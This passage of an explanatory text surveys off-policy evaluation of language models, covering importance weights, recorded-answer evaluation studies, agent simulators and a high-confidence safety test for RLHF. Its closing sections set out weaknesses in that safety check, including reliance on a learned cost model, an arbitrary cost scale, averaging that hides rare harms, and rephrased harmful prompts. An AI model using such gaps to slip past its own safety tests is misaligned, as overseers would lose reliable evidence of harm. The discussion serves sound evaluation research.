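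The earlier 20-step combination lock shows how large the error can be. Suppose each step is a token, the data come from coin flips, and the new model chooses correctly 90% of the time, which makes its true success rate 12%. Every token in the rewarded answer has a ratio of 1.8, so GRPO's and GSPO's weights are both 1.8 before clipping. Averaging the weighted rewards then gives an estimated success rate of about two in a million, however many answers the developer records.

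### Evaluating a model from recorded answers

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested whether exact weights work for evaluation. They recorded the answers of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. They then tried to evaluate four other configurations from these answers.

| Configuration evaluated | Effective sample size, raw weights | Effective sample size, smoothed weights | Recorded answers typical of this configuration |
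|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and prompt, new random seed | 26% | 99% | 80% |
| Same model, changed system prompt | 0.6% | 95% | 49% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 85% | 26% |

The first row should be 100%, since only the random seed changed. Landesberg and Narayan suspect that the recomputed token probabilities were unreliable, for example because the software splits text into tokens differently or gives varying results. With a different model or system prompt, the 4,961 answers provided only about as much information as 20 to 35 answers would.

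They ranked all five configurations and checked the order of each pair. Weighted importance sampling ordered only 38% of the pairs correctly, and its 95% intervals spanned about 70% of the scale. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but still only 47% of the pairs were in the right order. This is probably because the smoothed weights were almost equal, and an estimate with equal weights is the old configuration's average. A high effective sample size after smoothing is therefore not evidence that the estimate is accurate.

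Off-policy evaluation normally assumes that running the new policy is too expensive or dangerous. But a language model can generate new answers to old prompts cheaply, without showing them to users. Scoring the answers is the expensive part. Landesberg and Narayan had a cheap model score all the new answers, and used a more expensive model's scores for some of the old answers to correct the cheap model's errors. This method ranked 94% of the pairs of policies correctly.

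However, the scores the paper treated as true came from GPT-5, not from people. Four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful configuration, so those pairs should have been easy to rank. Even after correction, the cheap model overrated that configuration by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Corrections learned from one model's answers may not apply to another's, so the paper recommends checking them by scoring about 50 to 200 of each new model's answers with the more expensive method.

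### Treating an answer or a prompt as one action

One can also treat a whole answer as a single action. The horizon is then 1, so the bounds for single decisions apply, and there is no need to divide credit among tokens. But the weight is still the product of all the token ratios, so its variance is unchanged. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are also about 10<sup>470</sup> possible answers of 100 tokens, each a separate action, and almost none will appear in the data twice.

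Treating a smaller choice as the action helps more. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) treats the prompt given to the model as the action. If the software picks one of ten prompts with equal probability and the model stays the same, the weight for always using a particular prompt is 10 when that prompt was picked and 0 otherwise, however long the answers are. Of 100,000 recorded interactions, about 10,000 use each prompt. The data don't directly show how other prompts or another model would perform. When there are many prompts, the paper uses similarities between the generated sentences to share information across prompts.

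Human feedback can also come as rankings. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) uses lists of answers that people have ranked by preference to estimate the probability that another policy would agree with those people, without running a new study. This probability does not measure how good the new policy's own answers are.

### Conversations and agents

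Running a new model on old prompts is not enough to evaluate it when its actions affect what happens next. If an agent's first message changes, the user's reply or a software tool's output may change too, and the rest of the recorded conversation no longer applies. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a simulator on recorded interactions and runs the new agent in it. This avoids importance weights and works even if nobody knows which models produced the records. But as with the learned models discussed earlier, errors in the simulator bias the estimate.

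Weights remain useful if only a few choices change, such as which tools an agent uses, just as they do when a hospital revises one short stage of a treatment. Landesberg and Narayan suggest that recorded data may be enough for tool choices, short outputs and nearly identical models.

### A safety test for new models

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues apply the Seldonian search-and-test scheme to language models. They train a *reward model* to score helpfulness and a *cost model* to score harmfulness, both from people's comparisons of answers. They train a candidate to be helpful while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a limit. Finally, they accept the candidate only if a t-test shows, at 90% confidence, that its average cost is below the limit.

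The test doesn't need importance weights, because the constraint concerns the candidate's own answers and the proof works only if those are the answers scored. One line of the published algorithm refers to recorded pairs of prompts and answers, but scoring old answers wouldn't show whether the candidate meets the constraint. Using fresh answers from the candidate makes the test much easier than off-policy evaluation. With 4,000 of them, the margin is only about 2% of the standard deviation of the costs.

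The main test of the guarantee involved training a 1.5-billion-parameter model 30 times, each time on a resampled data set of 1,000 examples. No run produced an unsafe model, as measured by the cost model on a large separate data set. If the runs were independent, 30 safe results would be just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below the allowed 10%. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test rejects unsafe models.

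A second experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 for the safety test. The new method met all five cost limits, while an earlier method, Safe RLHF, missed the two strictest. Each method had only one run per limit. The published test also compares the average cost with zero instead of the chosen limit, which is correct only when the limit is zero.

On 100 new prompts, a GPT-4 model rated the new method's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. This difference could be due to chance.

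The guarantee treats the cost model's scores as the truth, so a harmful answer with a low score counts as safe. The cost model also learns only from comparisons. Its predicted probability that people find answer y more harmful than answer y′ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C(y)-C(y'))}} ,$$

where C is the cost. Adding 5 to every cost would leave all these predictions unchanged, but it could turn a safe model into an unsafe one under the test. Safe RLHF used additional training terms to push harmful answers' costs up and harmless answers' costs down, and the new method drops them. A limit of zero therefore has no fixed meaning.

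The constraint limits only the average harmfulness of answers, so many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that users will keep sending the same kinds of prompts, but acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.
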